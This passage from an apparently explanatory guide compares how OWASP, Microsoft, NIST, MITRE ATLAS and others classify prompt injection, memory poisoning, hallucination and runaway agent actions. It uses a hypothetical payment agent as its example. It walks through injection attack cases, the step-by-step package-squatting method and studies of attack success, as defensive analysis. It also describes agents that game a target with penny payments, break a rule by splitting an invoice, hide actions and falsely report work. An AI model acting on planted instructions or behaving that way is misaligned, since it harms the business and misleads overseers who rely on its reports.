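| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Mainly ASI01, ASI02 and ASI06 | The result: a changed goal, a misused tool or a corrupted memory |
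| OWASP Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations | Mainly T1, T2 and T6 | The result, as above |
| Microsoft's failure modes | Cross-domain prompt injection; goal hijacking | The technique; the result |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Under several attacker goals | What the attacker wants |
| Six-agency guidance | No category of its own | Where the problem arises |

LLM01 is the simplest of these categories. According to *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by a co-lead of OWASP's agentic list, it covers both direct injection, which comes from the person typing to the model, and indirect injection. The definition doesn't depend on the consequence, so LLM01 includes a planted line that produces a harmless poem as well as one that empties a bank account.

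OWASP broadened its prompt injection category, LLM01, in 2026. Invicti reports that it now covers instructions hidden in images, audio or video; injected text that persists in a model's memory; and the extra damage that injection can cause when the target is an agent. The category is still defined by a technique, but it now also includes many of the consequences.

MITRE ATLAS also lists direct and indirect injection as techniques. Analysts using it record the injection as one step and the attacker's later actions as further steps, so they don't need a combined category.

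### Categories for what the attacker achieves

OWASP's agentic list includes goal hijacking (ASI01), in which an attacker can hide a new goal for the agent in a PDF, an email, a retrieved document or another agent's output. In an example Sotiropoulos bases on the EchoLeak attack, a user asks an assistant to summarise an email thread, and a message in the thread changes the task to sending earlier emails to an outsider.

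In Sotiropoulos's example of tool misuse (ASI02), a tool accepts plain-language requests to clear out old items. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old. The agent then deletes them and sends the affected data outside the company, and it has permission for every step.

The definitions of ASI01 and ASI02 in Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* overlap, although the names suggest a clear division between a changed goal and a misused tool. ASI01 begins with attackers manipulating an agent's natural-language input, as LLM01 does, and ASI02 includes "prompt manipulation" among its causes. Both definitions mention stolen data, manipulated output and hijacked workflows as results. ASI01 is narrower than its name suggests, because it requires an attacker to manipulate the input. An agent that drifted from its goal because of poor training would have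 the same symptom but would not fit the definition.

OWASP's drafters seem to have hesitated over the names as well. In one summary slide, Sotiropoulos calls ASI01 "Agent Behavior Hijack" and ASI06 "Memory & Context Injection", while other slides in the same presentation use "goal" instead of "behavior" and "poisoning" instead of "injection". The second difference is between naming a technique (injection) and naming its result (poisoning).

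OWASP's earlier threats document also separates goals from tools. T6 (intent breaking and goal manipulation) covers attackers who exploit "the lack of separation between data and instructions" to change an agent's plans. OWASP relates T6 to LLM01 but says T6 goes further, because an attacker can plant objectives that shift how an agent reasons over a long period. T2 (tool misuse) covers attackers who trick an agent into abusing its tools while staying within its permissions. In one scenario, an attacker manipulates a booking agent's function call to reserve 500 seats instead of one.

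T2 and T6 overlap. OWASP's definition of T2 includes "agent hijacking", in which an agent takes in manipulated data and then acts on it, but OWASP also names agent hijacking as a common way to carry out T6. In one T2 scenario, an attacker uses prompt injection to change the agent's goal, and the agent then runs a malicious command. An analyst could reasonably classify this scenario as T6.

OWASP also mentions injection under deceptive behaviours (T7), identity spoofing (T9) and human manipulation (T15). In the T15 scenario, which is close to the furniture maker's case, an attacker uses indirect injection to make a business assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and an employee who trusts the assistant makes the payment. If the agent had sent the money itself, T2 or T6 would fit better because no human would have been manipulated, even though the flaw and the loss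 would be the same.

### When the injected text stays in memory

OWASP distinguishes memory poisoning (T1) from training data poisoning (LLM04) because memory poisoning corrupts an agent that is already running. When agents share memory, the damage can spread between them. In one scenario, an attacker plants incorrect refund policies in shared memory, and other customer-service agents apply them.

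ASI06 (memory and context poisoning) is the matching category in the agentic Top 10. It also covers document stores and the context the model receives at each step. Sotiropoulos cites an attack on Google's Gemini in which crafted text entered the model's long-term memory and still affected its answers weeks later. Sotiropoulos argues that developers increasingly adapt agents by adding to their memory instead of retraining the model, so risks that once belonged to a controlled training process now arise in systems already in use.

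Suppose the planted line in the timber supplier's invoice makes the furniture maker's agent store a new bank account for that supplier. A clerk notices the fraudulent invoice and deletes it. The next invoice is genuine, so a filter on incoming mail would find nothing wrong, but the agent looks up the supplier in its memory and pays the fraudster. The company has to find and remove the stored entry, which is a different task from blocking the original text.

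Memory poisoning does not always involve prompt injection, since the stored text can be a false statement with no instruction in it. ASI06 therefore falls only partly within LLM01.

### Microsoft's two categories

In the first version of its taxonomy, Microsoft classed cross-domain prompt injection (its term for indirect injection) and memory poisoning as existing failures that become more serious in agents. It classed agent compromise as a novel failure. Version 2.0 added goal hijacking in June 2026.

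Microsoft explained that the original taxonomy had not done enough to distinguish the mechanism of a compromise from the attacker's aim of redirecting the agent's goal. Microsoft contrasts goal hijacking with agent compromise, not with prompt injection. Goal hijacking happens "without fully compromising the underlying agent", so the two categories differ in how much the attacker controls.

Microsoft's explanation leaves testers to decide how to classify an email that contains an injection and changes the agent's goal. The most natural reading is that the email counts under both headings, since injection is the method and goal hijacking is the result. A company counting its incidents would then need to record the method and the result separately, as an analyst using ATLAS would.

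Microsoft and OWASP both have a goal-hijack category, but they did not arrive at it independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, Pete Bryan of the company's AI red team welcomes the team's chance to help shape OWASP's agentic list. Sotiropoulos also lists two members of that red team on the expert review board.

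### Sorting by objective or by origin

NIST AI 100-2 classifies attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal. An injected instruction that makes an agent reveal a customer list is an attack on privacy. One that makes the agent write a false account number is an attack on the integrity of the output, and one that sends the agent into an endless loop is an attack on availability. This arrangement helps a company decide which assets to protect, but it is less convenient for an engineer who wants everything about injection in one place.

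The six-agency guidance has five risk categories, none of them specifically for prompt injection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners first mention injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models, and give the example of a phishing email that causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. They mention it again when discussing attack surface, because a web search can bring hostile text into an agent's context. Within the five categories, they list injection under behaviour risks as one way to manipulate an agent, and they warn under structural risks that tools can send instructions back to the model.

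If a company gave each of the five categories to a different team, no team would have prompt injection as its main job. The agencies' recommendations partly make up for this. They include filters for injected text, checks on what tools return, and a clear order of priority among instructions. The agencies also caution that input controls only partly reduce the common risks.

### Is goal hijack a separate risk?

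The main argument for a separate category is that an injection's effects can last longer in an agent. A chatbot that obeys a planted instruction gives one bad answer, but an agent can carry the effect through many steps and into later sessions. Microsoft's red team often combined injection with memory poisoning in its tests, and found that one successful injection was enough for the agent to spread the planted instructions across later sessions.

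An attacker can also spread an attack over many steps. OWASP describes "gradual plan injection", in which the attacker adds small sub-goals to an agent's plan, each of which appears logical. No single message need contain anything that a filter would recognise as an attack. Microsoft reports that its testers had great success with attacks that built up during a session. It also found that detecting these attacks required analysing the whole session, which most of the systems it tested could not do.

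These differences also affect the remedies, and a team that read only about blocking hostile input might use none of the following. For goal manipulation, OWASP recommends having another model check the agent's behaviour for departures from its goal. For tool misuse, it recommends checks before a tool runs and limits on how often the agent can call it. For memory poisoning, it recommends snapshots so that a company can restore the memory to an earlier state.

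The objection to separate entries is that all these attacks exploit the same flaw. OWASP's definition of T6 attributes goal manipulation to the missing separation between data and instructions, which also causes ordinary injection. The older category, LLM01, now covers persistence in memory and the reach of agents, two of the features that were supposed to set hijacking apart. Separate entries can also make one weakness look like several, which could mislead a manager who counts how many listed risks the company has dealt with.

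The categories are also hard to apply in practice because an investigator cannot look up an agent's goal and has to infer it from what the agent did. When the furniture maker's agent pays the fraudster, it is still trying to pay a supplier by the due date. Two investigators could both read the categories correctly and still disagree, one concluding that the agent kept its goal and merely used the wrong account number, and the other that its goal became paying the fraudster.

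The argument that goal hijacking needs its own detection and recovery is stronger than the argument that it is a separate vulnerability. A goal-hijack category is useful when an attack builds up over many steps or outlasts the text that started it, because defenders then have to examine plans and memory as well as input. It adds little when a planted instruction causes a single bad payment. Evidence that hijackings regularly succeed against systems with good input defences would strengthen the case for the category, but Microsoft describes its red team's results as "high frequency" without giving rates.

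### How often injection succeeds

Two large studies from 2026 measured how often injection works, with very different designs.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with several AI developers and with government institutes in the UK and the US. In each of 41 scenarios, participants tried to make an agent take a specified harmful action by writing text for one place that an attacker could plausibly control, such as an email, a code file or a web page. In most scenarios, they also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing what it had done. In one of these, they had to get the agent to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

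The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools were more vulnerable (4.8%) than agents that operated a screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%). Participants also found templates that needed only small changes from one target to the next, and the most versatile worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

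Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, used a fixed set of attacks instead of human competitors. They gave agents 40 realistic computing tasks, such as repairing software and organising files, and planted instructions where the agents would come across them, including in file names, configuration files and the output of other programs. Across 26,220 attacked runs with no added defences, the attacks had an average success rate of 19.6% against the 19 models, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% depending on the model.

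| | Dziemian and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Written by people who could adapt after each attempt | 56 prepared scenarios |
| Length of test | One turn, with possibly several tool calls | A whole task with many steps |
| What counts as success | The harmful action and, in most scenarios, an answer that hides it | The planted text affects what the agent does |
| Lowest and highest rate | 0.5% and 8.5% | 3.2% and 41.9% |

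The higher rates in *INFUSE* do not mean that its attacks were better, because the competition counted every trial run that participants made while refining an attack, and most of its scenarios required concealment as well as harm. *INFUSE* also included several small or old models. Neither figure is an estimate of how often real attackers succeed. Dziemian and colleagues point out that their participants had more information than most attackers would, although each attack was limited to a single turn.

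Both designs also test persistence poorly, because the competition ended each attack after one turn and *INFUSE* started every run in a fresh environment. The results therefore provide a lot of evidence about injection as a technique but very little about an agent that carries a false bank account in its memory for weeks.

*INFUSE* also shows how the two kinds of category can work together. Nguyen and colleagues studied a single technique, but they divided their attacks into five groups by harm, such as stolen data and unauthorised changes to data. They also recorded the channel through which each agent received the planted text. Each run therefore has a technique, an entry point and a result, so nobody has to choose a single label for it.

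### Do better models remove the risk?

A model's general ability has been a poor guide to its resistance to prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against higher-scoring models, but the correlation was weak and could easily have been chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). With only 13 models, the study could have missed a real effect. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, and attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini (8.5% vs. 4.8%).

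Training for resistance appears to matter more. In the competition, the Claude and GPT families did better than most others, and within the Claude family the most capable model was also the hardest to attack. The researchers later reran 2,679 successful attacks on other models. These worked 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer can evidently make large improvements from one generation to the next.

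The *INFUSE* results are less orderly. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, 12.6% with the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% with the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as necessary preparation for the task and carried them out along with the user's work. It completed the user's work in 94.3% of attacked runs. Capable agents can also carry out an attacker's instructions, and some weak models may have low rates partly because they cannot complete tasks.

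The exact rankings are uncertain. The lowest rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs that a spending limit had cut short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence that the model resists attacks. The rates above also depend on another language model's judgements, which tended to miss successful attacks that human reviewers caught. When the researchers looked instead for traces such as altered files, GPT-5.4's rate rose to 19.6%, while GPT-5's stayed at about 26%.

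The software and instructions around a model can affect how often injection attacks succeed as much as the choice of model does. On a subset of tasks where agents were especially vulnerable, Nguyen and colleagues reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% by adding explicit warnings about injection to the agents' instructions. Using separate models to screen for unsafe content reduced it only to about 44%. They also repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22% worked again. Some of the others would probably have failed on the original systems too, because an attack that succeeds once often fails when repeated.

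Low success rates may also give little protection against a patient attacker. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 emails would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model in the competition, but participants still beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. The attacks that beat it also transferred best to the other models, working 44% to 81% of the time depending on the model.

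Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may resist these attacks better. But at least some attacks succeeded against each model tested, and training a model to resist injected text does not give it the fixed boundary between instructions and data that a parameterised query gives a database.

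## How do the taxonomies classify hallucination?

An agent can take a wrong action even when none of the documents it reads is malicious, because the model may fill a gap with something false. An investigator would then find no hostile email. Taxonomy publishers agree that this happens, but they name their categories after different parts of the event. OWASP alone has categories named after people's trust in the output, the output itself and the spread of the error.

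### What an agent can get wrong

An agent produces tool calls and reports on its own work as well as statements about the world, so it has more ways to be wrong than a chatbot. The furniture maker's accounts-payable agent could produce any of these:

- **A false fact.** It tells a supplier that English law voids any invoice more than 90 days old.
- **An invented tool or input.** It calls a payment-cancelling function that the company never built, or makes up a purchase-order number, as it did for the hinge supplier.
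- **A false picture of the system.** It schedules a payment to clear an outstanding balance, although the ledger query it has just run shows a balance of zero.
- **A false report of completed work.** Its daily report lists a payment that it never scheduled.

Some hallucinations are discovered much sooner than others. If an agent calls a function that does not exist, the harness returns an error and the agent usually tries something else. A false report can go unnoticed for months because the company relies on the report to find out whether anything went wrong.

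The academic survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) classifies agent hallucinations by the stage of the agent's work at which the error arises. Its five types are errors in reasoning (a faulty plan), execution (a wrong tool or input), perception (a misreading of the surroundings), memorisation (a fault in what the agent stores or retrieves) and communication (a false message between agents). An engineer can use the stage to decide which component to repair.

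*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies hallucinations by whether an agent's action is unfaithful to the task's instructions, the record of earlier steps, or what the agent has observed in its environment. This suits an auditor better, because each type identifies a record to check the output against. The false payment report contradicts the record of steps, and the unnecessary payment contradicts the result of the ledger query. The claim about English law contradicts neither, because the agent hasn't read the evidence against it.

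Unfaithful output can be true. Suppose the agent reports, without checking, that a payment has cleared, and the payment has cleared but nothing in the agent's records supports the report. A company that looks only for wrong results will not count this case, although the same behaviour will produce a false report the next time a payment fails.

### From overreliance to misinformation

OWASP first classified hallucination under Overreliance, entry *LLM09* in its 2023 list for LLM applications. The entry covered cases in which a model gives wrong information in an authoritative manner and "people or systems" trust it without checking. OWASP mentioned hallucination as the source of the wrong information but treated the missing check as the vulnerability. On this view, a company that verified every output would not have this vulnerability, however often its model was wrong. At the furniture maker,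 the weak point is the payment software that accepts any text as an order number.

OWASP's 2025 edition kept the number but changed the title to *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*. It defines the risk as false or misleading output that appears credible, and treats overreliance as a related issue that makes the damage worse. Hallucination is a major cause of misinformation in this version, but biased training data and incomplete information can also cause it. In one example, Air Canada's chatbot gave travellers wrong information, which led to a lawsuit against the airline. OWASP also describes a medical chatbot that harms patients because the company behind it did not ensure that it was accurate enough, and points out that the company is at risk even without an attacker.

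The new title moves responsibility towards the developer, but half of the eight remedies in the 2025 entry still concern people who read the output. OWASP tells companies to have these readers cross-check it, explain its limits to them, design interfaces that encourage caution, and train those readers. These measures help little when an agent pays an invoice before anyone reads about it. In that case, the useful remedies are retrieving information from trusted sources, training the model further and validating important outputs automatically.

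In 2026, OWASP moved misinformation from ninth place to seventh, partly because it ranked far higher in incident records than in practitioners' votes. The 2025 framing was mostly about users who trust fluent text, which Invicti considers too narrow for models that call tools and coordinate other agents. The new edition focuses on wrong answers that lead to wrong actions. In an example from Invicti, a developer's AI assistant reports a critical vulnerability that does not exist, and an on-call engineer spends three hours looking for it.

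The original label is still used elsewhere. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence overreliance* page lists hallucination as one reason not to trust a model's output, alongside leading prompts and manipulation by attackers. It also warns that people may assume "the AI checked it" when it may not have. A company that compares its risk register with published guidance therefore has to search under both names.

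### An attack that needs no attacker

OWASP's threats document for agents has a separate category, cascading hallucination attacks (T5), which it presents as an extension of misinformation. It describes two ways agents make the problem worse. Within a single agent, false output can return through memory or self-review, and the agent then relies on it again. In a multi-agent system, agents pass false information to one another in messages.

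Neither process requires an attacker. Suppose the furniture maker's agent writes in its memory that the hinge supplier gives a 5% discount for early payment, which the supplier has never offered. A month later, the agent retrieves the note, deducts 5% and records the deduction. The month after that, it finds both the note and a record of having taken the discount before.

Even so, the title calls T5 an attack, and all four of OWASP's scenarios begin with someone planting false information. In one, an attacker slips wrong product details into a sales agent's responses. In another, agents negotiate currency deals using false exchange rates from an attacker. The document's only example of a cascade without an attacker is in its introduction to the threats, where one agent mistakes an anomalous financial transaction for a legitimate one, and other agents validate the decision and act on it.

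The scenarios also overlap with memory poisoning (T1). An agent that trades on a planted exchange rate is repeating someone else's false data rather than inventing its own. The sales scenario, in which planted details build up in long-term memory, would fit T1 at least as well as T5. T5 adds the loop through which a false statement gathers support, and that loop works the same way whoever started it, so "Cascading hallucination" would be a more accurate title than "Cascading hallucination attacks". As with T7 (misaligned and deceptive behaviours), a team could wrongly rule out T5 for an agent that only trusted staff can reach.

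The remedies for T5 also work against accidental errors. OWASP recommends comparing several sources and checking AI-generated knowledge a second time before using it in critical decisions. It concedes that such checks will be as hard to scale as human review of everything agents do.

OWASP separates deceptive behaviour (T7) from hallucination on the grounds that deception comes from advanced reasoning, not just random error. It acknowledges some overlap between the two, and it classifies the Replit deletion, which involved a hallucinated database, under supply chain attacks. Investigators would struggle to tell deception from hallucination. If the accounts-payable agent reports a payment it never made, the model may have generated a plausible but false statement or concealed a failure, and its report would read the same in either case.

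### A trigger without its own category

Hallucination is not one of the ten categories in OWASP's agentic Top 10, possibly because it is not specific to agents. Sotiropoulos's presentation lists it among the risks of generative AI in general and groups the novel risks that agents bring separately. A company that uses both OWASP lists can still record a hallucination as misinformation. If it uses only the agentic list, the closest categories are cascading failures (ASI08) and human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09).

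Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a training lesson for developers, distinguishes ASI08 by how a fault spreads across linked agents, not by where it began. A hallucinated decision, a poisoned memory entry or a corrupted tool response can all start a cascade.

*Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, Henderson and Nagpal's draft of the ASI08 entry, gives an example in which a planning agent hallucinates that "Finance approved mass refunds" and a second agent processes thousands of refunds without validating the plan. The draft recommends putting an independent policy engine between planning and execution. In this example, the engine could check for a record of the approval before releasing any money.

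The same cascade can start accidentally or be triggered deliberately. In Sotiropoulos's example, a hallucination or an injected alert causes a detection agent to mistake ordinary network traffic for an imminent attack. The company's own defence agents then cause an outage by isolating networks and shutting down services.

A false reading can become true when agents act on it. *Cascading failures in agentic AI*, a guide from the security company Adversa AI, describes a hypothetical pricing agent that reads the stock level as 1,000 units when it is 1,100, and raises the price by 3%. A second agent, which orders stock, treats the higher price as a sign of weak demand and orders 5% less. Stock then falls, so the pricing agent raises the price again. After ten rounds, the price has gone from $100 to $298. An investigator who checked the stock at that point would find a real shortage.

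ASI08 covers a hallucination only if it spreads to other agents or processes. If an agent enters an invented purchase-order number in the ledger and nothing else uses it, the company has a false record but no cascade. The agentic list has no obvious category for that record, even though an auditor would want to know about it.

ASI09 brings back much of what OWASP used to call overreliance, usually with an attacker involved. In Sotiropoulos's example, an assistant tells a finance worker that a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified". A poisoned memory entry has influenced the check, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment. If the model had made up the verification, the worker would have seen the same sentence and could have made the same mistake.

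Sources differ on whether ASI09 would still apply without the poisoned entry. Sotiropoulos's definition begins with attackers who exploit people's trust. Snyk's *Human-agent trust exploitation* also covers unintentional abuse of trust and includes cases where the agent itself misleads people. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* lists the agent's fabricated explanations and sensitive actions without a confirmation step. The broader reading is more useful to a company designing approvals, because the worker needs to see evidence of the check, not just the agent's summary of it, whether or not the entry was poisoned.

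### Confabulation and other names

NIST AI 600-1 calls hallucination "confabulation" and defines it as a system confidently presenting false content. The definition also includes output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the system produced earlier in the same context. This suits agents well because an agent that reports a payment it never scheduled contradicts its own record of tool calls.

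NIST separates issues that OWASP combines in its misinformation entry. It discusses excessive trust in AI under "human-AI configuration", and the effects of false content on public information under "information integrity". A company using NIST's list could record the invented order number under confabulation and a clerk's failure to check it under human-AI configuration.

Microsoft's taxonomy lists hallucination as an existing safety failure. That classification suits a chatbot that gets a date wrong better than an agent that invents a bank account number. In the agent's case, the company may have assigned safety failures to people who review text and payment controls to people who look for intruders, so neither group would necessarily test what the agent enters in a payment form when information is missing.

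The MIT AI Risk Repository divides hallucination among several domains. False or misleading information is a subdomain of misinformation, overreliance falls under human-computer interaction, and unreliable performance falls under AI system safety. The invented order number probably fits best under unreliable performance, because it doesn't have to mislead anyone. The repository also classifies risks by cause, which is easier in this case because the AI system caused the harm unintentionally and after deployment.

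### When attackers make the invention real

MITRE ATLAS has no entry for hallucination as a mere error, but it includes two techniques that exploit it. In one, the attacker discovers which non-existent things, such as websites, email addresses or software packages, a model tends to mention. In the other, the attacker publishes a real version of one of them.

Software packages are the best-known case. Programmers build on ready-made packages that they download from public registries, where almost anyone can publish under an unused name. The attack works as follows:

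1. The attacker asks a coding assistant many ordinary programming questions and notes any recommended packages that do not exist.
2. The attacker picks a name that keeps coming up and registers a package under it, with malicious code inside.
3. A developer asks the assistant a similar question and receives the same name.
4. The developer installs the package, and the malicious code runs on the developer's computer.

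OWASP's 2023 edition describes a developer who trusts an assistant's suggestion of a non-existent package and ends up with a malicious one. The 2025 edition adds that attackers search for the package names that assistants commonly invent.

The attack is practical only if models repeat the package names they invent. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, found more than 205,000 different invented names in 576,000 code samples generated by 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. When the researchers reran 500 of the prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each, 43% of the names appeared every time. The models tested are now old, and current ones probably invent fewer names, but an attacker needs only a few names that recur reliably.

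To test whether people would install a package hallucinated by AI, a Lasso Security researcher registered an empty package under one such name, huggingface-cli. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months (*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, 2024).

A developer might notice an unfamiliar name, but a coding agent with permission to install software can complete the last two steps on its own, recommending the package and running it within the same task. The attack also defeats the simplest defence against hallucination, which is to check that the name exists in the registry, because the attacker has registered it. The company has to check who published the package and when, or restrict the agent to packages that someone has already approved.

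### How often models guess

One current measure of hallucination is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. A model can answer each question or say that it does not know. The firm takes the questions the model did not answer correctly and defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of those on which the model guessed.

| Model | Effort setting | Rate | When reported |
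|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Not stated | 4% | October 2026 |

The November figure comes from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The calculation leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false.

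Two hypothetical models, each asked 1,000 questions, show how much this matters. The knowledgeable one answers 700 correctly, gets 150 wrong and declines 150. The cautious one answers 200 correctly, gets 80 wrong and declines 720.

| | Knowledgeable model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ all not correct) | 50% | 10% |
| False answers as a share of all questions | 15% | 8% |
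| False answers as a share of answers given | 18% | 29% |

The cautious model has a much lower hallucination rate, but when it does answer, the answer is more likely to be false. A company that treats every answer as reliable would be worse off with this model, but a company that can send unanswered questions to a person might prefer it.

Declining to answer is useful in an agent because it lets someone else take over. If the model had left the hinge supplier's order number blank, a clerk could have asked the supplier for it. Sotiropoulos cites OpenAI research that found an emphasis on supplying answers increases hallucination, and a form that rejects blank fields creates similar pressure. A company can reduce this pressure by giving the agent a way to report missing information.

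AA-Omniscience is only partial evidence about agents. It tests whether a model knows facts, but not whether an agent gets tool inputs, ledger balances or reports of finished work right. An agent may also look up a fact that the model does not know, or misread a document that contains the right answer.

### How errors add up over a task

A low error rate per step can lead to a high error rate per task. If each step independently has a probability *p* of an error, the probability of at least one error in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of at least one error in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

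| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99% |

These are probabilities of an error, which doesn't always cause the task to fail. If the payment tool rejects the invented order number and the agent then asks a clerk, the task still succeeds. An agent that checks its results can recover from many mistakes.

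Real errors are also not independent, partly because they cluster in difficult tasks. Suppose one task in ten involves a confusing invoice layout that produces errors in 10% of steps, while the other nine tasks produce none. The average is still 1% per step, but only about 10% of 50-step tasks contain an error, and those tasks average five errors each. A company with this pattern would gain more from finding the confusing layout than from a small improvement across all invoices.

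Errors also cause further errors, because the harness puts each output back into the context. Once the agent has recorded a discount that does not exist, the chance that its next calculation for that supplier is wrong may be close to 100%. The 39% figure still holds if each step has a 1% chance of error when all earlier steps were correct.

Dividing work among agents can both reduce hallucination and spread it. In its 2023 entry, OWASP recommended splitting complex tasks among agents because it expected smaller jobs to reduce hallucination. In T5, messages between agents are one of the ways false information spreads. If dividing a task halves the error rate per step to 0.5% but the extra handovers double the number of steps to 100, the chance of at least one error is still about 39%.

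Adding agents as checkers works only if they check different evidence. Adversa AI describes a user who types "$100,0" and means $100. The planning agent reads it as $1,000, and the transfer agent prepares that amount. The compliance agent compares the original figure with a $500 limit and approves it. The risk agent then approves because compliance did, and the user loses $900.

If two checks each missed 10% of errors independently, only 1% would pass both. But when the risk agent accepts the compliance agent's approval, its review catches nothing that the compliance agent missed. Two copies of the same model may also misread a figure in the same way. Comparing the prepared transfer with the user's original request, and confirming any ambiguous amount with the user, would catch this error without a second model.

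## How do the taxonomies classify harmful actions that no attacker caused?

An agent can also cause harm when its information is correct and nobody is attacking it. It may misunderstand a request, fail to stop, or meet its target in a way its owner would not have accepted. None of the ten schemes has a category just for these cases. OWASP divides them among several categories, which concern the agent's powers, the resources it used, and its apparent aims.

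### Four routes to runaway action

The furniture maker's agent could make a wrong payment by any of four routes:

- **A misread instruction.** A manager tells the agent to settle everything the company owes the timber supplier by Friday. The agent also pays an invoice that the company is disputing, which the manager assumed it would leave out.
- **A loop that does not stop.** The bank's system times out, and the agent schedules the same payment eleven times.
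- **A shortcut that games the task.** The company's dashboard counts an invoice as overdue until someone schedules a payment for it. Told to get the overdue count to zero, the agent schedules a payment of one penny for every invoice.
- **Pursuit of a goal against instructions.** A £15,000 invoice falls due on a Sunday, when nobody is available to approve it. The agent's instructions forbid it to split invoices, but it makes two payments of £7,500 to meet the deadline.

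The penny payments and the split payment both meet a target in a way the company would reject, but the company already had a rule against splitting payments and none against penny payments. Without that rule, the split payment would also be a shortcut, so the classification depends partly on how thorough the company's instructions were.

Each cause needs a different fix. The manager can reword the request about the timber supplier, a limit on retries would end the loop, and a better dashboard would remove the advantage of paying a penny. Clearer wording would not have prevented the split payment, because the agent already had the rule.

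| Route | OWASP LLM Top 10 | OWASP agentic threats | OWASP agentic Top 10 | Six-agency guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | Excessive agency, if the agent had more power than it needed | T7 | ASI02, if the agent misuses a tool | Behaviour risks |
| Loop | Unbounded consumption | T4, which OWASP describes as an attack | ASI08, if the fault spreads | Structural risks, if agents hand work back and forth |
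| Shortcut | Excessive agency, on the same condition | T7 | ASI10, in some accounts | Behaviour risks |
| Pursuit against instructions | Excessive agency, on the same condition | T7 | ASI10 | Behaviour risks |

The six agencies' behaviour risks category is the closest match to runaway action, but it also covers agents that an attacker has manipulated. The MIT repository's question about intent could separate some of the routes to runaway action, because the split payment was the expected result of pursuing a goal, while the repeated payment was unintentional.

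### Excessive agency

Because OWASP defines excessive agency without regard to cause, it can apply to any of the four routes. The 2025 entry gives three root causes:

- **Excessive functionality** means that the agent's tools can do things its task does not require. A developer who wants an agent to read documents may install a ready-made tool that can also edit and delete them.
- **Excessive permissions** means that a tool has too much access to the systems behind it. A tool that only needs to read a database might log in with an account that can also change and delete records.
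- **Excessive autonomy** means that the agent can take high-impact actions without independent approval.

Functionality and permissions are easy to confuse. A developer who removes the delete function from a tool has reduced its functionality, but the tool's database account still has permission to delete records. If a bug produced a delete command anyway, the database would carry it out.

One control can work against several routes. If the furniture maker's bank accepted only payments that matched the full amount of an approved invoice, it would reject the pennies and the two halves of £15,000. It would still accept the eleven payments to the timber supplier, because each was for the right amount. To stop those, software outside the agent has to check whether the company has already paid. An auditor who looked only for unnecessary powers might find nothing wrong with this agent, since its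 job was to pay approved invoices of £4,200.

Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that excessive agency rose to third place in OWASP's 2026 list because companies now commonly use agents with memory, tools and file permissions. When OWASP first wrote the list, most applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the ranking. He argues that a system can repair its own security flaws only if it has enough agency, and that restricting it will leave it less secure. This is a reasonable concern for agents that maintain software, but a weaker objection to OWASP's category, which covers only power beyond what the task needs. An agent whose task is to repair code needs permission to change it, but the furniture maker's agent has no such task.

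### Unbounded consumption

A loop that runs up costs without touching a company's records falls under OWASP's "unbounded consumption". One request to an agent can lead to dozens or hundreds of operations, including further model calls, queries to outside services and retries of failed steps, Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs. The company may lose the service, or keep it and receive a very large bill, which security engineers call "denial of wallet".

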